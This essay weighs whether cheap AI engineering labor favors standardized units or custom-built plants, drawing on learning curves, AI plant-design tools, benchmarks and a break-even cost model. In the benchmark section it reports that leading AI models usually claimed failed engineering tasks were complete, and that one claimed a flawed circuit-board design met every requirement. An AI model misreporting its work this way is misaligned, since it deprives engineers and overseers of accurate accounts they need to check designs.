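# How Cheap AI Design Labor Affects the Choice Between Standardized Units and Custom-Built Plants

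## Unit size, standardization and the engineering of a plant

Companies add industrial capacity in two main ways. They can install many copies of a small standard product, as solar companies do with panels, or build one large plant designed for its site, as oil companies do with refineries. A panel maker spreads the cost of engineering one design over millions of panels, while a refinery owner pays for a design that nobody is likely to build again.

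Standard products are attractive partly because engineering hours are expensive. If AI systems make those hours cheap, the change could plausibly favor either small standard units or custom plants. Makers of small standard units could afford to redesign them more often, and a product that goes through more versions improves faster. But designing once and copying would save little money, so a builder might as well fit each plant to its site and customer.

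Cheap engineering could plausibly do both at once, and the dispute is over which effect is larger. The dispute is hard to settle while people treat "small" and "standard" as the same property.

### Size and standardization are separate choices

The terms "granular" and "lumpy", which describe unit size, come from research on energy technology. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) call a technology granular when its units are small and cheap and it grows by adding copies. A lumpy technology has large, costly, indivisible units and tends to grow through bigger units. The terms mark the ends of a continuum, which the same group illustrated in The Conversation with a million one-kilowatt solar panels and a single one-gigawatt reactor.

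How granular a technology is depends on the size of its units, however large the site. The Alta Wind Energy Center in California has 600 turbines, yet wind power is still fairly granular. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) points out that "construction site" is the wrong name for such a place, because crews only set up and connect machines that arrive finished from a factory.

Engineers fix a standardized design once, and builders repeat it many times with little change. A custom, or bespoke, design serves one site or one customer. Both small and large products can be standardized or custom. Small products are usually standardized, because a production line pays off only when it makes the same product many times, and that is probably why people confuse small size with standardization. Wilson and colleagues separate the two, listing standardization among the conditions on which the advantages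 of granular technologies depend.

| | Standardized design | Custom design |
|---|---|---|
| **Small unit** | Solar panel | One-off machined part |
| **Large unit** | Reactor series | Refinery |

A solar panel has a capacity of a few hundred watts and is the same product in Spain as in Chile. A machined part can also be small but unique, such as a replacement shaft for a pump whose maker has gone out of business. A refinery is large, and its engineers design it around the crude oils it will receive and the fuels its customers buy.

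People forget that large units can also be standardized, as some reactor series have been. South Korea built a run of domestically designed reactors, the OPR-1000, and France built its fleet in successive series of near-identical plants. Lovering (2025), in *Right-Sizing Reactors*, contrasts them with the United States, where many utilities, vendors and engineering firms built large reactors to a wide variety of designs. The units were comparably large in all three countries but far less standardized in the United States. Devanney, in *Shipyard Production of Nuclear Power*, wants to go further and build the largest reactors that a shipyard assembly line can produce.

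Standardization, like size, comes in degrees. Even the first plant of a new type is built mostly from components that manufacturers have supplied many times before, as the US energy laboratory NETL points out in its guidelines for cost studies.

### From concept to commissioning

Design labor is the work of specifying, calculating, drawing and coordinating a plant. Following a chemical or fuel plant through its stages helps show what would change if this labor became cheap. Companies name and divide the stages differently, but they follow much the same order.

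A project begins with a concept, which sets out what to make, how much, where and by which process. Engineers compare process routes and check whether any of them could work and be profitable. In *Demystifying Engineering Projects Part 2*, King gives the example of a terminal for liquid hydrogen, which has to stay at −253°C. The engineers already have to consider the gas that boils off and which materials survive the cold, because a wrong choice at this stage forces a costly redesign later. The concept work produces a simple diagram of the main process steps and a rough cost. Further study then produces proper flow diagrams and a preliminary equipment list.

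Front-end engineering turns this into a defined plant. Engineers simulate the process in each of its operating modes, including difficult ones such as running with a catalyst near the end of its life. They size pipes and relief valves and write data sheets for the vessels and pumps. King's *Demystifying Engineering Projects Part 3* treats the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how pipes, valves and instruments connect, as the central document of this stage. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the diagram and works out what would happen if conditions departed from the designers' intent. This is verification, the work of showing that a design is correct and safe, and it alternates with drawing during the design stage.

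Detailed engineering produces the construction drawings, equipment specifications, material choices and final layouts that contractors build from. Engineers also review the packages that equipment vendors send back. A change at this stage can mean repeating the hazard study.

The work starts to become physical during procurement. Engineers specify what to buy and compare bids, but a forge or fabrication shop then has to make each vessel, and some vessels take so long that the owner orders them during front-end engineering. Construction is almost entirely physical, and the remaining design labor is mostly answering questions from the field. For instance, if a vessel arrives with a thicker-walled nozzle than the drawing shows, a process engineer has to recalculate the flow before the crew can connect it.

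Commissioning, the last stage, brings the plant into operation. An engineer divides the plant into subsystems and decides the order in which they will start up. IndustryWeek's *What Is Plant Commissioning, Exactly?* describes how the contractor then finishes construction in that order. After that, crews pressure-test the pipework and check the instruments before the plant takes its first feed.

Most of the work is design until detailed engineering ends, and physical from procurement onward. The builder of a standard unit goes through the design stages once, and each later copy starts roughly at procurement, apart from work on foundations, connections and local permits. A custom plant goes through every stage. Cheap design labor would lower the cost of a custom project's early stages and might shorten them, but the forging and welding would take as long as before.

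Design hours also improve knowledge of what the plant will cost. *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011), a guideline from the cost engineers' association AACE International, relates the completeness of a design to the accuracy of its cost estimate. With at most 2 percent of the definition done, the final cost may be anywhere from 50 percent below the estimate to 100 percent above it. With 65 percent or more done, the widest typical range is 10 percent below to 15 percent above. The guideline adds that a very early estimate for a repeat project with good cost history can be as accurate as a much later estimate for a project with new technology. Repetition therefore provides some of the knowledge that a custom project has to get from engineering hours.

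Projects with little early design work also tend to go badly. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, reports data from Edward Merrow, a consultant who has studied large industrial projects for decades. Projects with good early definition usually kept to budget, while cost deviations of 50 percent or more were to be expected on those with poor definition. This correlation may arise because competent owners probably both plan and build well, but it suggests that owners often buy too little design. An article in Process Industry Informer describes plant designers who rely on rules of thumb because margins are low and design schedules are short. If that is typical, cheaper engineering would change how much design a plant gets as well as what the owner pays for it.

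### First plants, later plants and the learning rate

Engineers call the first plant built to a design first-of-a-kind, and one built after experience has accumulated nth-of-a-kind. The value of n is not fixed, but NETL's *Technology Learning Curve (FOAK to NOAK)* (2012) notes that analysts often treat the fifth or a later plant as the nth. Plants are counted separately for each supplier's technology, because rivals rarely share what they have learned. A proven plant with a large new critical subsystem counts as first-of-a-kind again, so a builder who substantially alters every plant may never reach the nth.

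The first plants to use a technology usually cost more than later ones, and design hours are only part of the reason. *Toward improved cost guidelines for advanced low-carbon technologies* (Rubin, Berghout and colleagues, 2021) lists spare equipment, oversized vessels and longer construction schedules as other reasons. The early systems for removing sulfur from coal-plant exhaust often included an entire spare absorber train in case another failed. Engineers specify such hardware because they don't yet know how the plant will perform, so free drawings would not remove the need for it. Sometimes the first plant costs less than the next few because it lacks components that nobody foresaw it would need, and it runs badly without them.

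Design labor is an indirect cost, a category that covers engineering, supervision, temporary facilities and administration. Materials, equipment and craft labor are direct costs. Estimators typically calculate the cost of the erected plant, then add indirect costs and an allowance for unexpected costs. Engineering is only one of the indirect costs, so cheap design could save only part of them, even when they are a large share of the total.

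The standard description of falling cost is the learning curve. If C₁ is the cost of the first unit and Cₙ the cost of the nth, then

Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵇ

and

learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

The exponent b determines how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies cost by 2⁻ᵇ, and the learning rate is the percentage drop per doubling. When b is 0.322, the learning rate is 20 percent. At that rate, if the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs about $107.

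Each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as many new units as the one before, which favors products with small units. A million solar panels represent about twenty doublings, and 64 reactors represent six. Learning rates also differ. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) cites a mean of 23 percent for solar modules, whereas *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) gives 2 to 15 percent for nuclear fission, with some studies finding that costs rose. NETL gives an example of a plant that turns coal into gas before burning it. The learning rate is 6 percent for the gasifier, 1 percent for the buildings and site preparation, and 4.3 percent for the whole plant. On those illustrative figures, the fifth plant costs about 10 percent less than the first.

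Many published learning rates are based on cumulative capacity rather than the number of units. If the units grew larger over the same period, some of the measured "learning" is the effect of size. Wilson and colleagues therefore calculate the rate both ways.

### Why plants grew large

Size lowers cost by a route of its own. Double the diameter of a pipe and its circumference doubles, so it needs roughly twice the steel at the same wall thickness, but it has four times the cross-section to carry fluid. Tanks and reactors behave in a similar way, and engineers sum this up in a rule of thumb:

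cost of large plant ÷ cost of small plant = (size of large plant ÷ size of small plant)ᵏ

where k is usually about 0.6. Doubling the size then raises total cost by about 52 percent and cuts the cost per unit of capacity by 24 percent. The rule is old: Moore (1959), in *Economies of Scale*, was already examining the ".6 factor" in metal processing and chemicals. Labor adds to the effect. The National Academy of Construction's *Diseconomies of Scale* observes that connecting a large piece of electrical equipment may take no longer than connecting a small one.

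The evidence for using an exponent of 0.6 for nuclear plants is weaker than its wide use suggests. Lovering traces the value to a 1983 survey of 28 studies whose exponents ran from 0.25 to 1, where 1 means that size brings no saving. All 28 studies relied on the same American reactors, completed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Her own later analysis of eight countries found a similar spread, and the countries with the largest savings from size had the worst cost escalation.

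With k = 0.6, a plant ten times as large costs about 40 percent as much per unit of capacity. The tenth small copy matches that only if the learning rate is about 24 percent, which is close to the solar figure. At 15 percent, the top of the fission range, the tenth copy still costs 58 percent as much as the first. Even at 24 percent, the ten copies cost an average of 57 percent as much as the first, so the small unit needs a longer production run to become the cheaper option, and the large design may also improve in that time.

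In *Small Modular Infrastructure*, Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013) argued that mass production generally matches the capital savings from size. They also claimed that the main operating advantage of large units is that they need fewer operators per unit of output, and that cheap automation can remove this advantage. Something similar holds for the people who design plants, since a vessel of twice the volume needs roughly the same drawings. Space Daily's report on the study lists design costs alongside operator labor among the expenses that large units spread over more output.

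Expensive engineering has therefore been a reason both to build large and to build copies, and cheap engineering weakens both reasons. On its own, a fall in the price of design labor favors units that are both smaller and more custom. A debate between solar panels and refineries leaves out small, custom units such as machined parts.

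## What AI does in plant engineering today, and why checking limits it

AI systems can already do much of the concept work for a chemical plant, at least for processes that engineers have written about many times. The best-tested example is a program that turns a description of a process into a flow diagram and then a simulation. Laub, Bosetti and Bardow (2026) built the program and compared it with human experts in the peer-reviewed paper *Text-to-flowsheet*.

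The program prompts a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, many times in a fixed order. The model lists the raw materials and then picks the next piece of equipment for each open stream, until every stream ends in a product. Between prompts, ordinary code does tasks such as calculating boiling points and swapping the outlets of a distillation column if the model has reversed them. An optimizer then fills in settings that the text left out, such as the number of stages in a column, until Aspen Plus, a standard commercial simulator, reaches a consistent solution. When the researchers instead asked for the whole flowsheet in a single prompt, the model failed to return usable output for 22 of 30 test processes.

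Those 30 descriptions came from an encyclopedia of industrial chemistry and a yearbook on process economics. Fifty chemical engineers drew 101 flowsheets from them. They had 15 minutes for each flowsheet and the same list of equipment types as the program. The researchers scored the similarity of each pair of flowsheets in two ways, by the edits a designer might make to turn one into the other and by how the equipment connects. For most of the processes, the program's flowsheet was about as similar to the engineers' flowsheets as those were to one another.

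This tests reading more than design, since every text described a known process. The simulations also contained errors that an engineer would have to catch. In the simulation of a process that makes aniline from phenol, the simulator's physical data lacked a mixture that distillation cannot fully separate. The simulation still converged, but with a lot of phenol in the product. In the simulation of an acetic acid process, the program left out an expansion chamber and connected only three of the five recycle streams.

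Other groups report similar abilities but tested them less rigorously. In *From Text to Simulation*, Tian, Du and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents separate roles, such as choosing the equipment and setting its operating conditions. The system produced valid simulations for 80.3 percent of its tasks and took 89 percent less time than experts working by hand. Both figures come from the developers' own evaluation, and a valid simulation may still describe a poor plant. *Sketch2Simulation* (2026) starts from drawings instead of text. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) reports calculation errors and oversimplified flowsheets, and concludes that experts still have to supervise the agent.

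Systems in which several AI agents share the work attract enthusiasm but are uncommon. *Multi-agent systems for chemical engineering*, a review by Rupprecht, Gao and colleagues (2025), tabulates only eight studies. Most handled a single task, such as drawing a diagram or optimizing one process, and most ran without human oversight. According to the review, one obstacle is that most commercial engineering software has no standard interface for agents to use.

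### Results on engineering software and drawings

Detailed engineering involves moving work between many programs, which AI agents do badly. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on a sample of 306 tasks from a set of 1,301 covering 26 professional programs. Automatic checkers examined the output files for correct geometry, physical feasibility and compliance with design rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. On tasks that required a prescribed sequence of programs, only 6 of 168 attempts succeeded.

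Four of those tasks also had a version in which the agent could choose its own software and was graded only on the final design. The seven models succeeded in 13 of 28 attempts at that version and in none of 28 at the original. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from transferring files, a problem that better file formats might fix without better models.

More worryingly, the strongest models usually declared the task complete when they had failed. This happened in 87 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74 percent of Claude Opus 5's, so an engineer learns very little from such a report. In one run, the agent gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the circuit board, then reported that the design met every requirement.

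AI is also worse at adapting an existing design than at reading or redrawing one, and adapting designs is the skill that cheap custom plants would need most. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on real bridge and tunnel drawings. The best model scored above 90 percent at answering questions about drawings and at redrawing single pages. The models were also given a finished sheet and new parameters, such as a slab that widens from 325 to 350 centimeters, and asked to produce the new sheet. Bar counts, lengths and schedules have to change with the slab while everything else stays the same. The best model got 48 percent of the changed values right, though this figure is rough because there were only 19 such tasks.

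Single parts are easier for AI to design. On the 100 tasks in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned an average of 61 percent of the available credit, and 85 percent when it rebuilt a part from a drawing. The test comes from a company, gNucleus AI. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that changed about 1,650 values in the computer model of a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. Within 15 simulations, the agent cut the strain measure it was minimizing by a third, and the calls to the AI model cost $19. A simulator scored every attempt, but most of the work on a plant has no such simulator.

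The researchers released most of these results as preprints in October and November 2026, and newer models may already do better.

### Scheduling an AP1000

The best-known industrial example is in construction planning. In July 2025, Westinghouse, which sells the large AP1000 reactor, announced a proof of concept with Google Cloud that would "autonomously generate and optimize" construction work packages (Westinghouse, 2025). A work package lists the tasks crews must perform in one part of the plant. Planners normally spend months deriving these tasks from the design documents.

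The companies showed the tool to journalists that November. Nuclear News' *Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?* (2025) describes a room that needs 345 tasks, including pipe fitting, steelwork and welding. The AI estimated that the work would take about 160 days and cost $3.8 million, allowing for late deliveries and absent workers. It then rearranged the tasks around these disruptions over ten rounds, and the cost estimate fell to about $2.8 million. According to Microgrid Knowledge's *A Google Cloud-Westinghouse Partnership is Using AI* (2025), the room holds air-handling equipment, and the tool produces a new schedule in seconds or minutes, while crews used to wait a week for one. Supervisors approve each change.

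The saving is 26 percent, but both numbers are the tool's own estimates for a demonstration, and nobody has compared them with a room that a crew built. The saving comes entirely from changing the order of work. The AP1000's design stays the same, and the tool depends on a complete 3D model that Westinghouse already has. In this case AI makes a standardized design cheaper to build, and Westinghouse can reuse what it learns on the next AP1000.

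### Plant-as-Code

Some of these problems arise because engineers store a design across separate documents. When an engineer replaces a pump, someone has to update the piping diagram, the hydraulic calculation, the layout, the instrument list and the control logic by hand. An AI agent works from the same documents. It can draw a diagram quickly but can't verify that the diagram agrees with the simulation.

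Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, propose treating a plant's design the way programmers treat software. They call the stored design Plant-as-Code and the way of working with it Design-Ops. A design change would go through four steps.

1. Engineers keep the whole design as machine-readable files under version control, which records who changed what and why. The files follow existing standards where possible. An agent can try out a change on a separate copy, called a branch, without touching the official design.
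2. Every item links to the information it came from. The size of a pipe points to a flow rate, which in turn points to the operating case that the plant has to handle. Nobody types the same number twice, so a change to the operating case immediately shows which pipes it affects.
3. Automatic tests run on each proposed change. If a test finds a pipe crossing a walkway, the agent reroutes the pipe and the test runs again. Conventional engineering software does the calculations, and the language model only coordinates.
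4. An engineer reviews the change together with the test results and authorizes it. Only then does it become part of the official design.

The tests form four layers. The examples below come partly from the proposal and partly from the software that Schweidtmann later built on it.

| Layer | What a program checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Each file has the right format | A design temperature is a number with a unit |
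| Semantic | Files agree with each other | A valve on the piping diagram is also in the instrument list |
| Physical | The plant obeys physical laws and equipment limits | The mass entering a unit equals the mass leaving it |
| Safety | Selected safety requirements hold | An emergency trip does not share a sensor with the control loop it backs up |

The four layers still leave gaps. Experienced engineers can see whether a piping layout will be easy to maintain, but they struggle to write that down as a rule. A second AI agent can review the layout, but its review isn't independent if it runs on the same model as the agent that designed it.

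The proposal's main claim is that verification limits the speed of design work, because agents propose designs faster than anyone can check them. Iterations that take weeks could take hours, but only if the checks can keep up. The comparison with software is also limited, because errors in plant design can be harder to undo. A company can withdraw a bad software release within minutes, but a shop may have already made a wrongly specified vessel by the time someone notices the error.

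Demeyer founded Acceleer, which is developing commercial software for AI-assisted plant engineering, so he stands to gain if companies adopt the idea. He also ran the industrial pilots that the article cites as evidence of much faster iterations. Those pilots used closed software and their details are confidential, so outsiders can't check the speedup.

### What the checks missed in an ammonia plant

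An open version of the idea followed within weeks. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) gave AI agents a written brief for a plant that makes 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. Over about 28 hours of recorded work, the agents produced a simulation, 14 sheets of piping diagrams, equipment data sheets, a 3D layout, a draft hazard study and a cost estimate. The design sessions cost $224 in AI model fees. Schweidtmann intervened eight times, counting the brief.

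Comparing the $224 with what a contractor would charge, which is vastly more, would be misleading because the $224 leaves out the human expertise, the session that coordinated the others and any independent review. No outside engineer has reviewed the design, and three of the eight relief valves still had no figure for required capacity. Ammonia production is also among the best-documented processes in the industry, so the case shows little about new ones. Even so, the result is a remarkable sign of how little a first draft may soon cost.

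Schweidtmann first tested the checks with 19 faults that he had written knowing the rules, and the checks caught all of them. A separate AI session then wrote 12 faults without seeing the rules. The checks identified four of these, for five reported only that something had changed, and for three gave no warning. The five included a relief valve that would open only after the pressure exceeded its vessel's design limit, and a drum at −33°C specified in ordinary carbon steel. A program can check a design only against rules that somebody has written, and a dangerous fault may not break any of them.

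Another test resembles what a custom builder would do with a standard plant. Schweidtmann asked an agent to raise the capacity by 20 percent on a tight budget. In 49 minutes and for $8.55, the agent changed 128 of the 161 files that the increase was expected to affect, and the checks reported zero errors. But the agent had increased the flows by 20 percent without resizing the pipes and vessels, which left 36 pipes too narrow for their flow. The checks missed this because no rule compared a flow with a pipe size. The agent did report the problem itself, but someone who looked only at the error count would not have known.

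AI reviewers helped somewhat, recording 93 findings, some of them serious. In one case, the designing agent had used heat-transfer figures for gases near atmospheric pressure in a section that runs at 150 bar. The designer and reviewer were the same model, though, so these findings can't show what both of them missed. Schweidtmann expects the cost of first drafts to fall much faster than the cost of checking, and his results support this.

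### One approval for many copies

If checking stays expensive, builders will still have a reason to standardize even when drafting is cheap. They can verify a standard design once and use the result for every copy, instead of having to verify each custom design separately.

The difference is largest where a regulator has to approve the design. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design separately from any site. A company that wants to build the reactor cites the certificate in its license application. The NRC then reviews the site and the owner but generally doesn't reopen design questions it has already settled.

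NuScale, a developer of small reactors, applied for certification at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in early 2023. The company says preparing the application took more than $500 million and over 2 million hours of labor. That cost would be hard to recover from one plant, but spread over 20 plants it comes to more than $25 million each.

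Certification also discourages changes. NuScale later raised the output of its reactor module from 50 to 77 megawatts and needed a second review, which took nearly two years and ended in May 2025. A standard design spreads the cost of its approval only if customers buy it, and nobody built the 50-megawatt version.

Companies have begun to use AI for permitting paperwork. Nuclear News reports that Aalo Atomics used Microsoft's AI tools to speed up permitting for a 10-megawatt reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, but the announcement gives no figure for the time saved. The project is also weak evidence about Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews, because it belongs to a pilot program in which the Department of Energy authorizes the reactors. AI of this kind helps applicants write their submissions, but the agency still has to read them and may receive more material.

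Most factories and chemical plants don't need a design certificate, but they do need a hazard study by a team of people, and usually permits and inspections. Every entry in the ammonia plant's hazard study remains a proposal until such a team has met. Standard designs therefore still have an advantage in these industries, but a smaller one than in nuclear power.

### Errors that every copy shares

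When a builder verifies a design once and then copies it, any mistake the verification missed ends up in every copy. In late 2021 the utility EDF, which operates France's series of near-identical reactors, discovered cracks in safety-related pipes at its Civaux plant and then at other reactors of the same and related series. It attributed the cracking mainly to the layout of the pipes, which reactors in a series share. EDF shut many reactors for inspection and repair, which contributed to the lowest French nuclear output in more than thirty years in 2022.

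A fleet of reactors, each with a different design, would probably not have lost so much output at once. But its operators would have had to look for different weaknesses in each plant, with much less experience of any one design. Copies give engineers more chances to notice a fault, and a repair that works on one copy should work on the rest. Shared errors are therefore a reason to run the first plant for a while before building a hundred copies, but a weaker reason to avoid standardization itself.

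Custom-built plants may also repeat one another's mistakes if the same AI model designs all of them from the same templates. This was less likely when separate teams of engineers designed the plants. Schweidtmann and Demeyer warn that an error in a shared template or check could spread to many designs at once. ChemE-as-Code already supplies its agents with 109 shared instruction files and 466 rules. If the low-pressure heat-transfer figures had been in one of those files, every plant designed with it might have had heat exchangers of the wrong size.

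Such an error could be harder to trace and repair than one in a standard product. It would show up as an oversized exchanger in one plant and a wrong pressure drop in another, so operators might take a long time to see the common cause. Custom plants designed by a single AI system could therefore share errors much as standard units do, but each plant would need its own repair.

### If checking becomes cheap, and if it stays slow

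Suppose first that people still do the checking and that it stays slow. A plant design might need 100,000 hours of engineering, 70,000 for drafting and 30,000 for checking (the split is invented, but the logic doesn't depend on it). A builder who copies an existing design avoids most of those hours. If AI does the drafting for free, a custom design still needs 30,000 hours, so a copy keeps 30 percent of its original advantage in engineering cost. The break-even calculation for custom design therefore has to include the cost of checking as well as drafting.

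Delays in approval could matter more than the hours of work involved. If drafting is nearly free, companies will probably submit many more designs, while the number of qualified reviewers grows slowly. Each custom design would then wait longer for approval, and builders in a hurry would choose an already approved design. Cheap design labor could therefore push industry toward standard units, even though it lowers the price of custom drawings.

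Checking could instead become about as cheap as drafting. In the ammonia project, AI review and the resulting fixes accounted for only about a quarter of the $224, or nearly half including the work of closing out open issues. If such reviews were good enough to rely on, verifying a custom plant would cost hardly more than verifying a copy, and this reason to standardize would mostly disappear.

The checks are not good enough yet, as the 12 unseen faults show, but a plausible way to improve them is to write a new rule for each fault they miss. A rule is a small piece of code that works on every later design, so the cost of writing it is spread over all the plants that use it, however different they are. A regulator could then approve the checking software once and accept any design that passes, which would standardize the software and let the plants vary. But an error in the software would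 affect every plant approved with it, so the regulator would have to examine the software at least as carefully as it now examines a reactor.

The law would have to change too. Current engineering codes are written for designs that a person has taken responsibility for. When one AI agent drafts a design and another accepts it, no person has done so. Schweidtmann argues that regulators need rules on who approves such a design and which automatic checks count as evidence.

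Checking will probably become cheap first where mistakes do little damage and a simulation or quick physical test can reveal them. The one-off pump shaft is a good candidate, since a workshop can measure and run it before anyone depends on it. Reactors and large chemical plants are likely to need human approval for much longer, and in those industries cheap drafting does the least to make custom design attractive.

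## When custom design pays: spreading design cost over copies

The choice between a standard design and a custom one depends on more than the cost of approval. A standard design can still be the wrong choice if it fits its sites badly or if builders gain little from repeating it. A short formula compares these costs with design cost and shows how far cheap design labor can shift the choice.

### The break-even condition

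Suppose a company needs N plants. The cost of each standard plant includes its share of one design and one approval, some adaptation to the site, and construction. Construction costs more when the design doesn't quite fit the site, but less as builders learn from earlier copies. The cost of a custom plant includes a full design and approval, and construction with no added cost from a poor fit. In the simplest version of this model, custom builders learn nothing from one plant to the next.

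average cost of a standard plant = (D + A) ÷ N + S + B × (1 + m) × L

cost of a custom plant = D + A + B

D is the cost of a design, A the cost of an approval and S the cost of adaptation at each site. B is what the first plant would cost to build if the design fit perfectly, and m is the mismatch as a fraction of B. L, the average effect of learning over the N plants, is the mean of 1, 2⁻ᵇ, 3⁻ᵇ, …, N⁻ᵇ, where b is the learning-curve exponent. Without learning, L is 1.

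Custom design is cheaper when

B × [(1 + m) × L − 1] + S > (D + A) × (1 − 1/N)

The left side is the extra cost of building and adapting a standard plant, and the right side is what it saves on design and approval. If learning outweighs mismatch, the bracket is negative. The standard plant is then cheaper to both design and build, so custom design can cost less overall only if adaptation is very expensive.

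If design labor became free, D would drop to zero, and so would S if adaptation is all design work. The condition would shrink to

B × [(1 + m) × L − 1] > A × (1 − 1/N)

Once design is free, D no longer appears in the comparison, and only mismatch, learning and approval determine which plant is cheaper. The original price of engineering affects only how much the comparison shifts as design becomes free.

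### Ten plants, before and after design becomes cheap

Suppose ten plants cost $1,000 million each to build. A design costs $100 million and an approval $20 million. Adapting the standard design costs $10 million per site, and its imperfect fit adds 5 percent to the build cost. Design labor then becomes 90 percent cheaper, which reduces the cost of design and adaptation but not of approval.

| Learning rate | Design and adaptation cost | Standard plant (average) | Custom plant | Cheaper option |
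|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Original | $962m | $1,120m | Standard, by $158m |
| 5% | 90% lower | $944m | $1,030m | Standard, by $86m |
| None | Original | $1,072m | $1,120m | Standard, by $48m |
| None | 90% lower | $1,054m | $1,030m | Custom, by $24m |

In the first row, the standard plant's share of design and approval costs is $12 million, and adapting it costs $10 million. Mismatch raises the build cost to $1,050 million, and learning lowers the average over ten plants to about $940 million. The 5 percent learning rate is close to the 4.3 percent in NETL's illustration of a coal gasification plant.

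Cheap design saves a custom builder $90 million per plant but a standard builder only $18 million, so the standard plant's cost advantage shrinks by $72 million at either learning rate. An advantage of $158 million falls to $86 million, while one of $48 million disappears and the custom plant becomes $24 million cheaper.

Even after design costs fall, a learning rate just over 1 percent is enough to keep the standard plant cheaper than the custom one. Custom builders probably learn too, since the same crews and suppliers may work on one plant after another, so the comparison depends on the gap between the two rates. If standard builders learn at 5 percent, custom builders would need to learn at about 4 percent to match them on cost.

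Some evidence suggests that builders of one-off projects learn slowly. Locatelli cites a study of 245 large dams, which engineers have to fit to their valleys. Cost forecasts for the dams were no more accurate in later decades than in earlier ones. This only weakly supports assuming no learning, because builders may get better at building without getting better at forecasting.

The number of copies matters less than one might expect. At a 5 percent learning rate, the standard design pays off from the second plant at the original design cost, and from the third once that cost falls. With no learning and cheap design, it never pays off, however many copies are built, because mismatch then costs $50 million per plant and each copy saves at most $30 million in design and approval.

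Even without learning, the standard plant would still be the better choice after the fall in design cost if each approval cost more than about $47 million. NuScale says it spent more than ten times that preparing one application. With a 5 percent learning rate, the standard plant would keep an advantage of about $70 million even if approval also became 90 percent cheaper.

Cheap design therefore makes custom plants the better choice only where standardization saves little on both learning and approval. Such industries may well exist, since some studies of nuclear plants found that costs rose with repetition, although nuclear approval is expensive.

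The first customer may prefer a custom plant even when standard plants cost less on average. Suppose the vendor spreads design and approval costs evenly over ten plants but charges each customer the build cost of their own plant. At the original design cost, the first standard plant costs $1,072 million, which is less than a custom plant. After design cost falls, it costs $1,054 million against $1,030 million for a custom plant, although the ten customers together would still pay less for standard plants. At a 5 percent learning rate, the second copy costs about $1,002 million. A vendor who expects to sell all ten could therefore start the series by discounting the first plant by about $24 million.

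### Engineering's share of a plant's cost

In the example, design costs 10 percent of the build cost, or 9 percent of a custom plant's total cost at the original prices. Government cost-estimating guidelines give similar figures, but those figures cover other services as well as design.

NETL (2021) puts the contractor's services at 15 to 20 percent of the "bare erected cost", which covers equipment, on-site facilities and installation labor. For a plant that uses a proven process, the services are roughly 10 to 15 percent of the total cost once the recommended allowance for unexpected costs is included. NETL wrote the guideline for power plants but says analysts can also apply it to plants that make hydrogen, synthesis gas or liquid fuel from coal, so the figure is a rough guide for chemical plants too. Design alone is a smaller share because the services also include procurement, scheduling,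 site safety and field inspection.

The most detailed cost breakdown for gas and solar power is *Capital Cost and Performance Characteristics for Utility-Scale Electric Power Generating Technologies* (2024), which the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy prepared for the US Energy Information Administration. Its 1,227-megawatt combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the exhaust heat of gas turbines to run a steam turbine, costs $1,065 million, about as much as a plant in the example. Its 150-megawatt solar farm costs $225 million.

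| Plant | Contractor's engineering and management, share of total cost | Owner's studies, permits and management, share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel or chemical plant (NETL) | About 10–15% | Not comparable |
| Combined-cycle gas plant (EIA) | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| Solar farm (EIA) | 5.6% | 4.7% |

For the solar farm, the contractor's share even includes cranes, scaffolding, freight and sales taxes. The owner's share includes the owner's engineers, but also lawyers and start-up staff. The two shares add up to about 14 percent for the gas plant and 10 percent for the solar farm, which is an upper limit for design, approval and management combined.

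The assumed 10 percent is therefore reasonable for a chemical plant and probably too high for a gas plant or solar farm. Lowering the design cost in the example from $100 million to $60 million doesn't change which option wins in any of the four rows, but cheap design then shifts the comparison by only about $40 million per plant instead of $72 million.

EIA's dollar figures are out of date for gas plants. *Cost to Build a Natural Gas-Fired Power Plant Surges 66%, BNEF Says* (Saul, 2026) reports that the average combined-cycle project in the United States cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, up from less than $1,500 in 2023. These figures, from the research firm BloombergNEF, may include more costs than EIA's, which exclude financing. If engineering fees rose more slowly than other costs, engineering is now an even smaller share of the total cost.

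Standardization partly explains these low shares. Turbines, heat-recovery boilers and other major equipment make up 30 percent of the gas plant's cost, and their prices already include the manufacturers' design work. The same is true of solar panels. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks*, the reference factory makes 1.5 gigawatts of 600-watt panels a year, or 2.5 million panels. If a new panel design cost $10 million (an invented figure), spreading that cost over the first year's output would add $4 to each panel. The panels in EIA's solar farm cost $185 each.

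The measured shares therefore describe plants built largely from standard machines. A plant with specially designed turbines would need far more engineering, so cheap design could save its owner much more than 6 percent. But the turbine manufacturer would lose the learning that comes from building the same model many times.

Cheap engineering might save more by preventing unexpected costs than by reducing fees. The contractor's allowance for these costs on EIA's gas plant is $95 million, 1.5 times the cost of all the contractor's engineering and management. NETL attributes such costs to incomplete project definition and engineering, so an owner with cheap design hours could avoid some of them by completing more of the design before construction.

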